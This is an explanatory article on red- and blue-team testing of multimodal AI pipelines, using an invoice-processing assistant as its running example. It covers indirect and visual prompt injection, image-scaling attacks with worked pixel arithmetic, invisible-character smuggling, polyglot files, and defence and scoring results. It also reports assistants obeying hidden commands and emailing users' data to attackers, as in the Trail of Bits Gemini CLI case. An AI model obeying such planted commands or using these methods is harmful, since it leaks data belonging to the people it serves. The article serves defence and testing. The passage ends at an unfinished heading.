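# Red-team and blue-team testing of multimodal AI pipelines: authorised use, teaching and dual-use tools

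## What do red and blue teams test in a multimodal pipeline?

A multimodal pipeline takes an image, sound recording, video or document from upload through an AI model to the model's output or action. Companies use such pipelines to process receipts, screen job applications and answer email with attachments. Many of the files come from strangers, so a pipeline usually includes sanitization, which removes, rewrites or blocks possibly harmful content before it reaches the model. The owner can test the sanitization by asking a red team, made up of people or programs, to attack the system and try to get something harmful through. A blue team, also made up of people or programs, defends the system by trying to detect the attacks and fixing the weaknesses the red team finds.

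One example of a multimodal pipeline is an assistant in a company's accounts department. Suppliers upload invoices as PDFs or phone photographs. The assistant reads the amount and due date, compares them with earlier invoices, and can send email, for instance to ask a supplier for a missing order number. Each upload goes through a file-type check, decoding, metadata removal, resizing, re-encoding, text extraction, a content filter, the model, an output check and finally the tool call that sends the email. Real products order these steps differently and skip some. The owner worries that an invoice could get the assistant to email the company's other invoices to an outsider.

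### Prompt injection

An invoice could carry a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions placed in material that a model reads and meant to make it act against its user's wishes. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers fixed SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs.

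David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. The reason is that a database treats commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything in its input.

Who the attacker is matters a good deal. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes an attacker who is the system's main user from one who controls only a document or web page that the model will take in. An accounts clerk who types trick questions to extract the assistant's confidential setup instructions is the first kind, and NIST calls this direct prompt injection. (The definition above doesn't quite fit this case, because the clerk overrides the developer's wishes.) A supplier who plants a command in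 an invoice is using indirect prompt injection. The supplier never logs in and may never see a reply, but the command runs with whatever permissions the company gave its assistant. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's system to approve it. These attacks can work even if nobody at the receiving end makes a mistake. Underhill (2026) points out in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that an assistant can expose company data simply by reading a malicious email, PDF or calendar invitation.

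It is harder to say how often this happens outside laboratories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* covers the August 2026 risk list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, yet recorded incidents alone would not have placed it in the top ten. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to prevent injection, so that fewer clear-cut cases reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if the attacks were rare.

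### The invoice's path, step by step

The file-type check is meant to reject files of the wrong kind, such as a renamed program. It can examine the ending of the file name, the type that the sender's software declares, and the signature, a short run of bytes at the start of a file that marks its format. The name is weak evidence, because a script renamed as a PNG picture can still run as a script, as in an example from Theodo's *Mastering File Upload Security* (2023). OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet* warns that senders can fake the declared type and that attackers can easily get around signature checks. An invoice with a planted command passes all these checks because it is a real PDF.

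Decoding turns the file's bytes into pages or pixels. It rejects files too damaged to open and removes little else. The danger at this step is to the decoder. OWASP lists files that exploit flaws in the parsing software, and small archives that unpack into enough data to fill a server. Owen-Jackson's *Stress-testing multimodal AI applications is a new frontier for red teams* quotes IBM's Ruben Boonen as saying that the libraries that parse images and extract their text "have had issues". A red team that tests only the model's behaviour would miss this kind of flaw, because the damage happens before the model receives anything.

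Removing a PDF's metadata deletes data about the file, such as its author and creation date, but leaves anything printed on the page and any text stored elsewhere in the file. Shekhar's *Attachment-Borne Attacks* uses almost the same case, a customer's billing PDF, and lists the text layer, form fields and embedded objects alongside the metadata as places where text can sit. Nobody looks at most of these when opening the file.

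Engineers shrink page images to reduce cost and to fit the dimensions that the model accepts, but shrinking can weaken some attacks and enable others. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted commands in documents and showed them to six models, once as text and once as page images. With one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, they also varied the image width and the type size. When either went from its smallest to its largest setting, the rate at which Qwen obeyed a command to replace its answer rose by more than 25 percentage points. Coarser images therefore weaken some commands, but Qwen also did worse on ordinary questions, where its score fell from 48.72 to 42.21 at the coarsest setting. Shrinking can also enable an image-scaling attack, in which the picture shows different content after the pipeline shrinks it.

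Re-encoding an image writes its pixels to a new file and discards the old one. OWASP recommends this and states that it destroys any malicious content injected in the image. That claim is fair for program code hidden in the file's bytes but too strong for a sentence visible in the picture, because a re-encoded invoice must stay legible to be useful, and any malicious sentence on it will stay legible too.

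Text extraction produces the words that later steps check. Software can copy the text layer of a PDF, but a photograph requires optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies letters by their shapes. The two methods can produce different text for the same page, because a text layer may contain words that aren't visible on the page. If the filter checks one version and the model receives the other, the model can receive text that the filter didn't check.

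The content filter blocks forbidden words, topics or phrasings. David C stresses that an attacker can reword a command in endless ways, so no list of bad phrases can be complete, even for typed text. Pictures and recordings pose a more basic problem. An image file holds colour values and a recording holds sound samples, so a typed-text filter has no characters to compare until other software extracts or transcribes the text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a user sending an innocent typed message with a photograph that contains the dangerous request. The filter passes the message, then the vision model reads the photograph and complies. When an image carries such a command against the user's wishes, the attack is a visual prompt injection. Cloudflare's *How to prevent prompt injection* uses the broader term multimodal injection, which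 also covers audio files and PDFs. The obvious fix is to filter extracted and transcribed text as well, but this works only as well as the extraction does.

The next part to test is the model. The earlier gaps matter more if it readily obeys words in a picture. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of harmless but contradictory instructions, one typed and one drawn as an image. The models followed the typed instruction 2 to 300 times as often as the drawn one, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because developers train models to obey typed instructions and to describe pictures. Their defence, Pictionary, uses this difference by turning all untrusted text into pictures before the model reads it, while leaving the user's request typed.

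An owner should not rely too heavily on that gap. When the only instruction was in the picture, all six models followed it almost every time. Liu and colleagues found that models often transcribed a command from a page image without carrying it out, but the result depended on the model and the command. GPT-5-nano obeyed a typed command to add a line to its answer 78% of the time and never obeyed the same command in an image. Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed a command in a page image to replace its whole answer 78% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also say that Pictionary offers no protection against attacks that arrive as images, such as one in a photographed invoice.

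The output check inspects the model's reply before the pipeline uses it. It can stop a reply that contains bank details or an unknown address. NIST treats this stage as a separate risk because applications sometimes turn a model's output into a command that runs without human supervision. The check can miss output that looks right. In one trial by Liu and colleagues, Qwen answered the user's question correctly but also added the marker the attacker had asked for. A check that only compared the invoice total with the page would have passed that reply.

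The assistant sends the email at the tool-call stage, where the owner can set limits that do not depend on the model's judgement. David C advises assuming the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the assistant can reach. He also passes on the rule that while a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For the invoice assistant, this could mean writing only to the address already on file for that supplier. OWASP (2026), announcing its new list, quoted the list's founder, Steve Wilson, who similarly advised assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and putting enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do. Such limits reduce the damage but do not prevent it, because a fooled assistant can still send a wrong statement to a permitted address.

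### Red, blue and purple teams

The colours date from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US military in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. The method was also used to test decisions. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, used a red and a blue team to explore which contractor should win an aircraft contract. The University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) still covers this broader sense. It includes "alternative analysis", the deliberate use of independent critical thought to improve decisions, and lists the blue team as an optional element.

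Computer security adopted the narrower sense, in which one group breaks into a network and another defends it. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* defines the red team as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack", and gives it the aim of showing what works for the defenders as well as what fails. For the invoice assistant, the red team prepares hostile invoices and the blue team watches the logs. David C recommends recording the model's full input and output and its tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones can give an early warning.

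A purple team temporarily combines the red and blue teams. The red team repeats one attack while the blue team adjusts its detection until it catches the attack reliably. This is quicker than exchanging reports, but people who work that closely can start to share assumptions, so some organisations bring in outsiders.

### Stress tests, penetration tests and benchmarks

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system whose owner knows about the test and is ready for it. The main result is a list of ways in. A red-team exercise usually adds surprise to test the defenders' alertness too. A stress test is a planned series of attacks on a pipeline, scored against criteria set beforehand. The criteria stay fixed, though the attackers may change their methods as they learn. For the invoice assistant, one criterion might be that no uploaded file ever causes an email to an unknown address.

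A fixed benchmark runs the same attacks on every system, so teams can compare systems and the blue team can quickly check that a repair has not broken something else. It also makes defences look stronger than they are. Zhang and colleagues tested Pictionary on GPT-5.4 mini with hostile commands in user-supplied documents, which is close to the invoice case. Against seven fixed attack templates, the defence cut the attack success rate (the share of attempts that meet a stated definition of success) from 75% to 0%. Against automated attackers that adapted to the defence, the rate was 17.8% with the defence and 100% without it. They also paid about $20,000 for 144 hours of work by seven human experts on a separate set of banking tasks, which helps explain why many teams stop at the benchmark.

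When Liu and colleagues let an attacker try up to eight prepared commands in turn, Qwen and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost most of the protection that images had given them against added lines and altered formatting. GPT-5-nano resisted much better. Zero successful attacks on a fixed benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who can try again, as a supplier can by sending another invoice.

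### The dual-use problem

A program that generates hostile test invoices is a dual-use tool, one that serves both defence and attack without modification. If the red team runs it against the company's own invoice assistant, the blue team learns which step to repair. If somebody sends the same files to a stranger's invoice assistant, that assistant may email the stranger's records to the sender. The sender needs no password, because the assistant normally accepts files from outsiders. The two cases differ in authorisation, meaning permission from someone entitled to give it for that system, and no step in either pipeline can detect whether the sender has it. The stranger also gets no report and may never learn that the assistant needs repair.

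## Why can a sanitization step be defeated, and how is it repaired?

Most of the gaps on the invoice's path exist because the check examines one version of a file and the model receives another. For example, the check may read a PDF's text layer while the model receives an image of the page. An attacker needs a file that is harmless in the version checked but harmful in the version the model receives.

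The filter and the model can receive different versions of the text even when both versions come from the same pixels. If text-recognition software fails on distorted lettering that the model can still read, the filter checks a transcript that is missing the command.

Running the check last, on exactly what the model receives, would help, but owners often can't do this. A company that rents its model sends each image to the provider, whose software may shrink it again, so the model receives a version that the company's filter never checked. Shrinking is the best-studied mismatch of this kind, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

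### A row of eight pixels

Suppose an image has a row of eight greyscale pixels, where 0 is black and 255 is white, but the model accepts only two. Nearest-neighbour, the simplest shrinking method, keeps one pixel from each group of four and discards the rest. An attacker who knows which two pixels survive sets those to 0 and leaves the other six at 200. The full-size row is light grey with two black pixels, but the shrunken row is solid black.

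If the pipeline instead averages each group of four pixels, one 0 and three 200s become 150, so the shrunken row is a slightly darker grey. To make that row black, the attacker would have to blacken all eight original pixels, which anyone looking at the original would notice.

The same method works across both the width and height of a picture. Specks placed where the resizing step samples pixels can form a different picture, or a sentence, that appears only in the smaller copy.

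### Why real image software has the flaw

Xiao, Chen and colleagues introduced the image-scaling attack in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). They used it to make image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent mislabel pictures, even though those services hid how they shrank images. Quiring, Klein and colleagues worked out why the attack succeeds in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020).

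Their explanation needs two numbers. The scaling ratio is how many times smaller the picture becomes in each direction, which is four in the toy row. The kernel width is how many neighbouring pixels the software combines, in each direction, to make one new pixel. Nearest-neighbour has a kernel width of one. For a square picture, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most

(kernel width ÷ scaling ratio)².

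With a kernel width of one and a scaling ratio of four, the downscaler uses one pixel in sixteen. The attacker changes only those pixels, so the full-size picture still looks harmless. A larger upload raises the ratio and makes the attack harder to notice. If the kernel is as wide as the ratio, every pixel affects the result, and the attacker has to visibly alter the full-size picture to control the small one.

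Quiring and colleagues then read the source code of three popular image libraries. For the three most common scaling methods, OpenCV and TensorFlow used kernels of one, two or four pixels, regardless of image size. Pillow widened its kernel as the scaling ratio increased, except in nearest-neighbour mode. In a test with 36 volunteers, participants missed most of the attack images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow at ratios above five, but always noticed those made for Pillow's wider kernels. All three machine-learning frameworks in the study used bilinear scaling by default, so a product's exposure could depend on which library its programmers chose.

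### Two repairs for shrinking

Averaging, which programmers call area scaling, is the simpler repair. Quiring and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks against it, meaning attacks that take the defence into account. Both always produced the picture the attacker wanted after shrinking, but they also always ruined the cover picture. The attacks still failed when the attacker could pick the most convenient cover picture for each target.

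Averaging takes some time, because the software must process every pixel, and it can blur detail. It also leaves a trace of the attack, such as the 150 in the toy row where an untouched row would give 200. In the experiments, these traces no longer produced the attacker's chosen label, but they sometimes prevented the recognition network from giving the right one.

The other repair cleans the picture before shrinking it. The software works out which pixels the shrinker will use and replaces each with the median, or middle value, of its neighbours. The median excludes neighbours that the shrinker will also use, since the attacker may have altered them too. In the toy row, every remaining neighbour is 200, so the specks disappear.

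| How the pipeline shrinks the row | Untouched row | Row with two specks |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 200, 200 | 0, 0 |
| Average of each four | 200, 200 | 150, 150 |
| Median repair, then nearest-neighbour | 200, 200 | 200, 200 |

To defeat the median filter, an attacker must change about half the neighbouring pixels, and the volunteers spotted the vast majority of such attempts. The filter restored the network's original answer for almost every attack image and did little harm to unaltered ones. Its running time grows with the square of the scaling ratio, but it took roughly a tenth of the time the recognition network needed for one picture. A faster version uses a random neighbour instead of the median and loses some image quality.

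*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) accepts that the 2020 defences easily block plain scaling attacks. It examines an attack that combines the weakness in image shrinking with adversarial examples, tiny pixel changes that make a model misread a picture. Detection adds a further layer of defence. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) reliably detected attacks that replace the whole shrunken image, even when the attacker knew of the detector, and did well when only a small part had changed. The pipeline still needs a way to handle flagged invoices, and a person has to look at them.

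The 2020 experiments tested a network that names the main object in a photograph. An attacker who wants a model to read a sentence may have an easier job, because lettering only has to stand out from its background. Grey letters at 150 on a background of 200 are pale but legible. Averaging brings the model's copy closer to what a person sees from a distance, since the eye also blends fine specks, but a model may still read faint text that people overlook. Averaging is worth having on the invoice assistant, but it doesn't justify letting text in a picture trigger an email.

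### When two different pictures become the same input

Averaging also discards information, which creates a different kind of mismatch. Four pixels of 150, 250, 150 and 250 average 200, as do four pixels of 200. A person sees stripes in the first set and plain grey in the second, but the model receives the same number for both.

In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) built pairs of different full pictures that become identical when the pipeline shrinks them. In one pair, the first picture contains three marks and the second contains two, but they match bit for bit after the pipeline halves their width and height. A model asked to count the marks receives the same input for both, so it can't do better than chance across the pair. Telling it to look again or reason for longer cannot help, because the third mark never reached it.

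Whether such a pair exists depends only on the shrinking step, so an owner can check without using the model. The software turns many whole numbers into fewer by multiplying them by fixed whole-number weights and adding them up. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that some patterns of brightness changes must then cancel to exactly zero. An attacker can use such a pattern only if it changes no pixel by more than 255 levels, the largest change a pixel allows.

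They examined 20 setups, all using bicubic shrinking, a common method that gives nearby pixels more weight. Seventeen setups, all of which shrink by a whole-number ratio such as two, allowed a pair. The other three, which shrink by a fractional ratio such as one and a half, did not. At a ratio of two, changes of three brightness levels are enough to cancel. At one and a half, the smallest cancelling pattern away from the picture's edges would need a change of more than five billion levels.

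The three exclusions cover only patterns that cancel exactly. The software also rounds its results, so two particular pictures might still round to the same output.

Averaging doesn't remove this flaw. At whole-number ratios, it allowed exact collisions in every case the researchers could reconstruct. Using a fractional ratio blocks the construction for bicubic shrinking in the setups they tested. Sending pictures at their original size avoids the problem entirely but takes more computation per picture.

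For the invoice assistant, a collision is a smaller worry than the scaling attack because it can hide something from the model but can't deliver a command. Collisions matter more when the model does the checking, such as when a website uses one to screen pictures that people will later see at full size. They are also hard to construct. Of 200 benchmark pictures that the researchers had resized to suit the method, 48 yielded a pair, and only eight of those pairs had clearly legible marks. Ordinary pictures rarely have a suitable size, though an attacker can choose the size.

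### The attack on working assistants

When TU Braunschweig (2020) announced the defences of Quiring and colleagues, co-author Konrad Rieck said that nobody had yet reported a real attack. In August 2025, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed that attackers could still exploit the flaw in commercial products and could now use it to deliver a prompt injection. It describes pictures that look harmless at full size but display a written command when shrunk.

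Trail of Bits succeeded against several Google products: Gemini's web and programming interfaces, the developer workbench Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Gemini CLI, which programmers use from a command line. It also succeeded against Genspark, an AI product from another company. The problem may persist with newer models. They often accept pictures of varying size, but Trail of Bits points out that the software around the model may still shrink them.

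In the main demonstration, a user gave Gemini CLI an ordinary-looking picture. A command hidden in the picture made the assistant use Zapier, a service that connects applications, to email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The user saw no preview of the shrunken picture and no request for approval.

The assistant didn't ask for confirmation because Trail of Bits had used Zapier's default configuration, which marked the connection as trusted and so approved every action in advance. According to the Gemini CLI documentation, the assistant asks before each action unless the user's configuration turns the trust setting on. The demonstration therefore needed both a shrinking step that revealed hidden text and a setting that let the assistant act on that text without asking. Without that setting, the user would have seen an unexpected request to send an email and could have refused.

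That does limit the finding, but I wouldn't rely on it too much if the setting came with the connection, because many users copy a supplied configuration without reading it.

The documentation also describes an approval prompt with options to always allow a tool or a whole connection. A single hasty click to always allow the connection puts the user in the same position as Zapier's configuration did.

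Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, has since described the wider problem of indirect prompt injection as an ongoing one, not one that can be solved once, in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. The post covers Google's office software in general and neither confirms nor disputes the scaling result.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploaded pictures instead of shrinking them. This removes the mismatch, because the model receives the same picture that the user sent. However, the pipeline then rejects large files, and phone photographs of invoices are often large.

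If a product must shrink pictures, Trail of Bits recommends showing users the version that the model receives, even in command-line tools. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture instead, so a careful user would have inspected the wrong one. But a preview only works if somebody looks at it, and the invoice assistant may process a hundred attachments overnight.

The firm's third recommendation, which it considers the strongest, is that text inside a picture should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. This rule also covers commands that arrive by a route nobody has thought of. Confirming each action takes the clerk time, though, and a clerk who approves fifty emails a day may stop reading them. An owner can reduce that burden by requiring confirmation only for unusual actions, such as an email to a new address.

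Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling in their 2020 paper, whereas Trail of Bits warns against relying on a search for the least vulnerable method, since attacks aren't confined to the three methods it exploited. An owner who controls the shrinking has good evidence from the 2020 tests that averaging makes the attack much harder to hide. For someone who rents a model and can't tell how the provider shrinks pictures, the limits on size and on actions are more dependable.

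### Data hidden in pixel values

Steganography can hide a message in differences too small for anyone to see. A common method stores it in the last binary digit of each colour value, so that a 200 stays 200 or becomes 201. The picture looks ordinary to both a person and a content filter, and a vision model would not normally decode the message either. The danger comes from other software that can decode it, for example when an assistant is allowed to run code on uploaded files, or when an attacker uses pictures to carry stolen data out of a company.

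Re-encoding an image can destroy a message hidden in its pixel values if the new format is lossy, meaning that it saves space by storing approximate values. In JPEG, for example, a pixel that went in as 201 may come out as 199, and changes like this turn the message into noise. PNG preserves pixel values exactly, so saving the picture as a PNG leaves the message intact. For this purpose, OWASP's advice to re-encode uploads therefore requires a lossy format, and even then some methods spread a message widely enough to survive the compression.

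Stronger compression destroys more of the hidden data but also more of the invoice. Small print blurs first, which is a problem if the assistant must read a bank account number. Re-encoding also destroys evidence, so a blue team that wants to study an attack has to keep the original somewhere the assistant can't reach.

### Invisible characters in text

Text can also hide content, because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters with no visible shape. A sentence written in them doesn't appear on screen, but software still passes it to the model with the rest of the text. Security researchers call this ASCII smuggling.

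The security company FireTail tried it on several chatbots. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok were susceptible, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted. Google told FireTail that this wasn't a security bug, since it "can only result in social engineering", meaning tricking a person. That argument is reasonable for a chatbot whose user has to paste in the text, but weaker for an assistant that reads email or invoices by itself.

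A related trick uses visible characters that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic forms of the letter a. Cakiroglu and colleagues cite earlier work by Nicholas Boucher and others in which strings that look identical reach a language model as different tokens. A filter that searches for a forbidden word can miss it when a letter is replaced with a lookalike.

The usual repair is normalisation, which converts variant forms of a character to one standard form. Standard normalisation leaves many invisible characters in place and doesn't turn Cyrillic letters into Latin ones, so a pipeline also needs rules for removing or flagging both. The filter and the model must then both receive the cleaned text, or they will again be processing different versions.

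Overly broad cleaning damages legitimate text. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to stop certain letters within a word from joining, and several Indian scripts use similar characters to select the right letter shape. Deleting them all produces misspelt words. Converting every Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one would garble a Russian supplier's name. One common form of normalisation turns 10² into 102, which can corrupt even an English invoice. A more careful rule allows an invisible character only where the surrounding script uses it, but somebody has to write and maintain it for each script.

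### Files that are valid in two formats

A polyglot is a file that two programs can open as two different formats. One file can be both a JPEG picture and a ZIP archive, because a JPEG has its signature at the start and a ZIP keeps its table of contents at the end. The type check and the filter may treat such an upload as a picture and find nothing wrong. If a later step guesses the format again and opens the file as an archive, it reaches unchecked contents.

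Strict parsing closes this gap. The pipeline decides the format once, makes every later step use that format, and rejects any file containing bytes that the format doesn't account for. Alternatively, it can build a new file from the parts it parsed and discard the rest. Re-encoding a picture works well in this case, even to PNG, because the extra archive isn't part of the pixels.

Strict parsing can reject legitimate files that don't fully follow the format's standard. Some phones store a short video after the still picture in the same file, and a strict parser may reject these photos. Old accounting programs and office scanners produce PDFs that break the standard in small ways, but ordinary PDF readers open them without warning. An owner who turns on strict parsing should expect a few suppliers to call about rejected invoices, and will need someone to handle those by hand.

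### Sound

Sound recordings may have the same weakness as pictures. A recording is a long row of numbers, and a speech model usually takes a fixed count of them per second, so the pipeline often has to shorten the row. If it keeps every fourth number and drops the rest, high-pitched sound can turn into a different, lower sound in the model's copy. The standard repair in audio engineering is to filter out the high frequencies before shortening the row. This does roughly what averaging does for the row of pixels, but it takes a little processing time and removes some treble.

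There is much less evidence for audio than for images. The abstract for the 2025 Black Hat Europe talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* lists audio transformations among the preprocessing steps that can become routes for prompt injection. Trail of Bits leaves voice AI to future work. A red team testing a voice assistant can at least listen to both the uploaded recording and the downsampled version, since a command that appears in only one of them would reveal the flaw.

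## How is a sanitization step scored, and how well have such steps held up?

Suppose a red team sends the invoice assistant 300 hostile files and none of them gets it to send an email. Whether that should reassure the owner depends on which attacker the team imitated, what it counted as success, how hard it tried, and how many legitimate invoices the defences blocked. The team should settle these points before sending the first file, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick the definitions that give the best score.

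### Planning the test

A threat model states who the attacker is, what they control and what they know. For the invoice assistant, the attacker might be a supplier who controls one uploaded file and can't change the clerk's request. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model, from highest to lowest: inspecting its internal workings, seeing its outputs and the numerical scores behind them, and seeing only its outputs. A supplier who never gets a reply has even less access, but could rent the same model and practise on it.

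The threat model also determines which defences are worth testing. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) describes images that make a model produce endless text, which runs up its owner's computing bill. Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's filter for text and images, rated all 50 attack samples safe. Its 13 categories cover content such as violence and hate speech, not wasted computation, so a good score on them wouldn't show whether the filter can detect this attack.

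Success has to be defined exactly enough that two people would count it the same way. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) put a hostile line of text on scanned documents and then asked models ordinary questions about them. In one experiment, the attack succeeded only if the model called the tool, with the exact details, that the attacker had chosen; announcing the call was not enough. In another, it succeeded if the reply revealed a private fact that the model had been told to keep secret. The attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 47% of cases in the first experiment and 99% in the second.

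Software can check a tool call, but researchers often use another AI model to judge free text, and the choice of judge can change the score a lot. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used two AI judges to score the same attacks, run with no defence in place. One judge counted 61.4% as successes, and the other, which required an exact match, counted 15.7%. Checking the judge against human ratings helps. In *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), nine people rated each of 400 conversations, and the AI judge agreed with their consensus on safety violations 92.3% of the time.

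A test also needs clean controls, which are harmless files that resemble the hostile ones. Without them, a filter that blocks every upload would get a perfect score. The choice of controls also affects the measured false-alarm rate. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, used only pictures that a filter had already rated safe, and replaced any question that set off a false alarm. They reported false alarms on 0.0% to 0.4% of unaltered pictures. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that this figure reflects the selection, not the filters, although the selection suited a study designed to isolate the effect of an attack. The owner of an invoice assistant should test a random sample of last month's real invoices, including any crumpled ones.

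The attack budget is the number of tries, time and money the red team gets. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 1,600 tries per task. With Claude Opus 4.7, a single try with their basic method worked on 4% of tasks, but the full budget raised that to 47%. A success rate reported without the budget therefore leaves out much of the result.

The blue team should tune its defence on one set of files and measure it on another, because the defence may otherwise fit the quirks of the first set. Zhao and colleagues set their detector's thresholds on 30 hostile and 30 clean images, froze them, and then tested on 70 of each. Attackers can overfit too. Zhang, Ge and colleagues trained an automated attacker on 80 cases and tested it on 320 others. Against Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it did almost as well on requests it had never practised (45.3%) as on those it had (48.1%), so it had learned more than answers to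 particular requests.

After a repair, the red team repeats the attacks that worked, tries new ones, and reruns the clean controls to check whether the repair blocks honest files. *CART* (2026) describes an automated version that keeps a record of past failures, retests them as the system changes, and uses each result to choose the next test. For every model with a baseline for comparison, it found more failures than replaying a fixed list did. Because the search targets weak spots, it will find an unusually high share of failures, so *CART* warns that its results do not estimate failure rates in real use.

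### What the attack success rate says about zero

If six of 300 hostile invoices get an email out, the attack success rate is 2%.

If none of the 300 does, the measured rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. Suppose that each file really has a 1% chance of getting through. Then each has a 99% chance of failing, and the chance that all 300 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

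A system with a true rate of 1% would pass this test about one time in twenty, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. The rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials, gives nearly the same answer. A system with a true rate of 0.5% would pass 22% of the time, so the result is compatible with that rate.

Low rates add up when an attacker can try again. With a 2% chance per try, the chance that 50 independent tries all fail is

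0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

which leaves a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. Even at 1%, the most that the clean test of 300 files would allow, an attacker needs only 69 tries for an even chance. A supplier who sends six invoices a month gets there within a year.

Both calculations assume that the tries are independent, but real ones seldom are. The 64% figure may be too high for an attacker who repeats the same trick fifty times, because those tries will mostly fail together, and too low for one who learns from each failure.

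### False positives and the flood of alarms

The false positive rate is the share of harmless files that a defence blocks or flags. Because attacks are rare, even a rate of 0.5% makes the alarms hard to use. In a month with 100,000 uploaded images, ten of them hostile, a detector with that rate that catches 90% of attacks would flag about 500 harmless images and nine hostile ones.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
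|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 500 | about 509 |
| Passed | 1 | about 99,490 | about 99,491 |

Only nine of the 509 alarms are real, which is under 2%. A clerk who spends one minute on each alarm would need more than eight hours to find the nine bad invoices.

For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. By the rule of three, showing that a detector's rate is that low would take about 33,000 clean images with no false alarms. The blue team could set the detector to flag only the clearest cases, but it would then miss more attacks. A low-effort response to an alarm, such as automatically asking the supplier to resend the invoice as plain text, may be better than a more sensitive detector.

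An attacker can also cause false alarms. Shi and colleagues altered harmless pictures slightly, so that they still looked ordinary, and Llama Guard 3 Vision then flagged 78.4% of them as unsafe. JPEG compression lowered this only to 71.2%, and smoothing by averaging to 61.4%. The attacker needed access to the filter's internal workings, which anyone can get by downloading an open filter. The pictures fooled other filters less than 4% of the time. Shi and colleagues expect that users who keep seeing honest requests refused will eventually switch the filter off.

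### Defences against commands written on a document

The experiment by Chen and colleagues is the closest match to the invoice assistant. They used 100 scanned documents, each paired with an ordinary user question, and gave each model a tool to call only if the user's request required it. The attacker could change only the scanned image. They tuned the hostile images against models with no added defence, then tested several defences on the finished images.

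| Added defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Shrinking the picture by half, then enlarging it | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Instruction to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Extracted text with suspected commands removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
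| Full extracted text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

JPEG compression, which works here by making the letters less clear, roughly halved the attack's success rate on two models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still followed most of the commands. Blurring the image by shrinking and enlarging it was the best defence for GPT-5.5 but a poor one for Gemini. An owner who picked a defence from one model's results and later changed models could lose most of the protection without noticing.

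Filtering the text worked poorly because the filter deleted the command from the transcript, but the model still received the original picture with the command on it. Marking the full transcript as untrusted worked better, perhaps because the model then saw the command and the label together.

With only 100 tasks per model, small differences could easily be due to chance. A result of 47 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 37% to 57%, and scores of 5% and 6% are too close to justify choosing one defence over another. The comparison also covers only attack success, so an owner would still need to find out how often each defence makes the model misread a legitimate invoice.

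A larger reservation is that Chen and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to these defences, as they stress. Another of their experiments suggests what adaptation can do. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people can connect to a chat service, wraps messages from outsiders in warnings and tells the model not to obey those messages. Chen and colleagues tuned a combined text and image attack against a simulated version with those warnings. The attack succeeded in 90% of cases with GPT-5.5 and in every case with Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0% and 32% for text alone.

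An attacker doesn't always need to practise on the exact target. Chen and colleagues tested pictures tuned against Claude Opus 4.7 on other models, and the pictures worked in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Keeping the choice of model secret therefore helps somewhat, but it doesn't replace a defence.

### Defences against text that appears after shrinking

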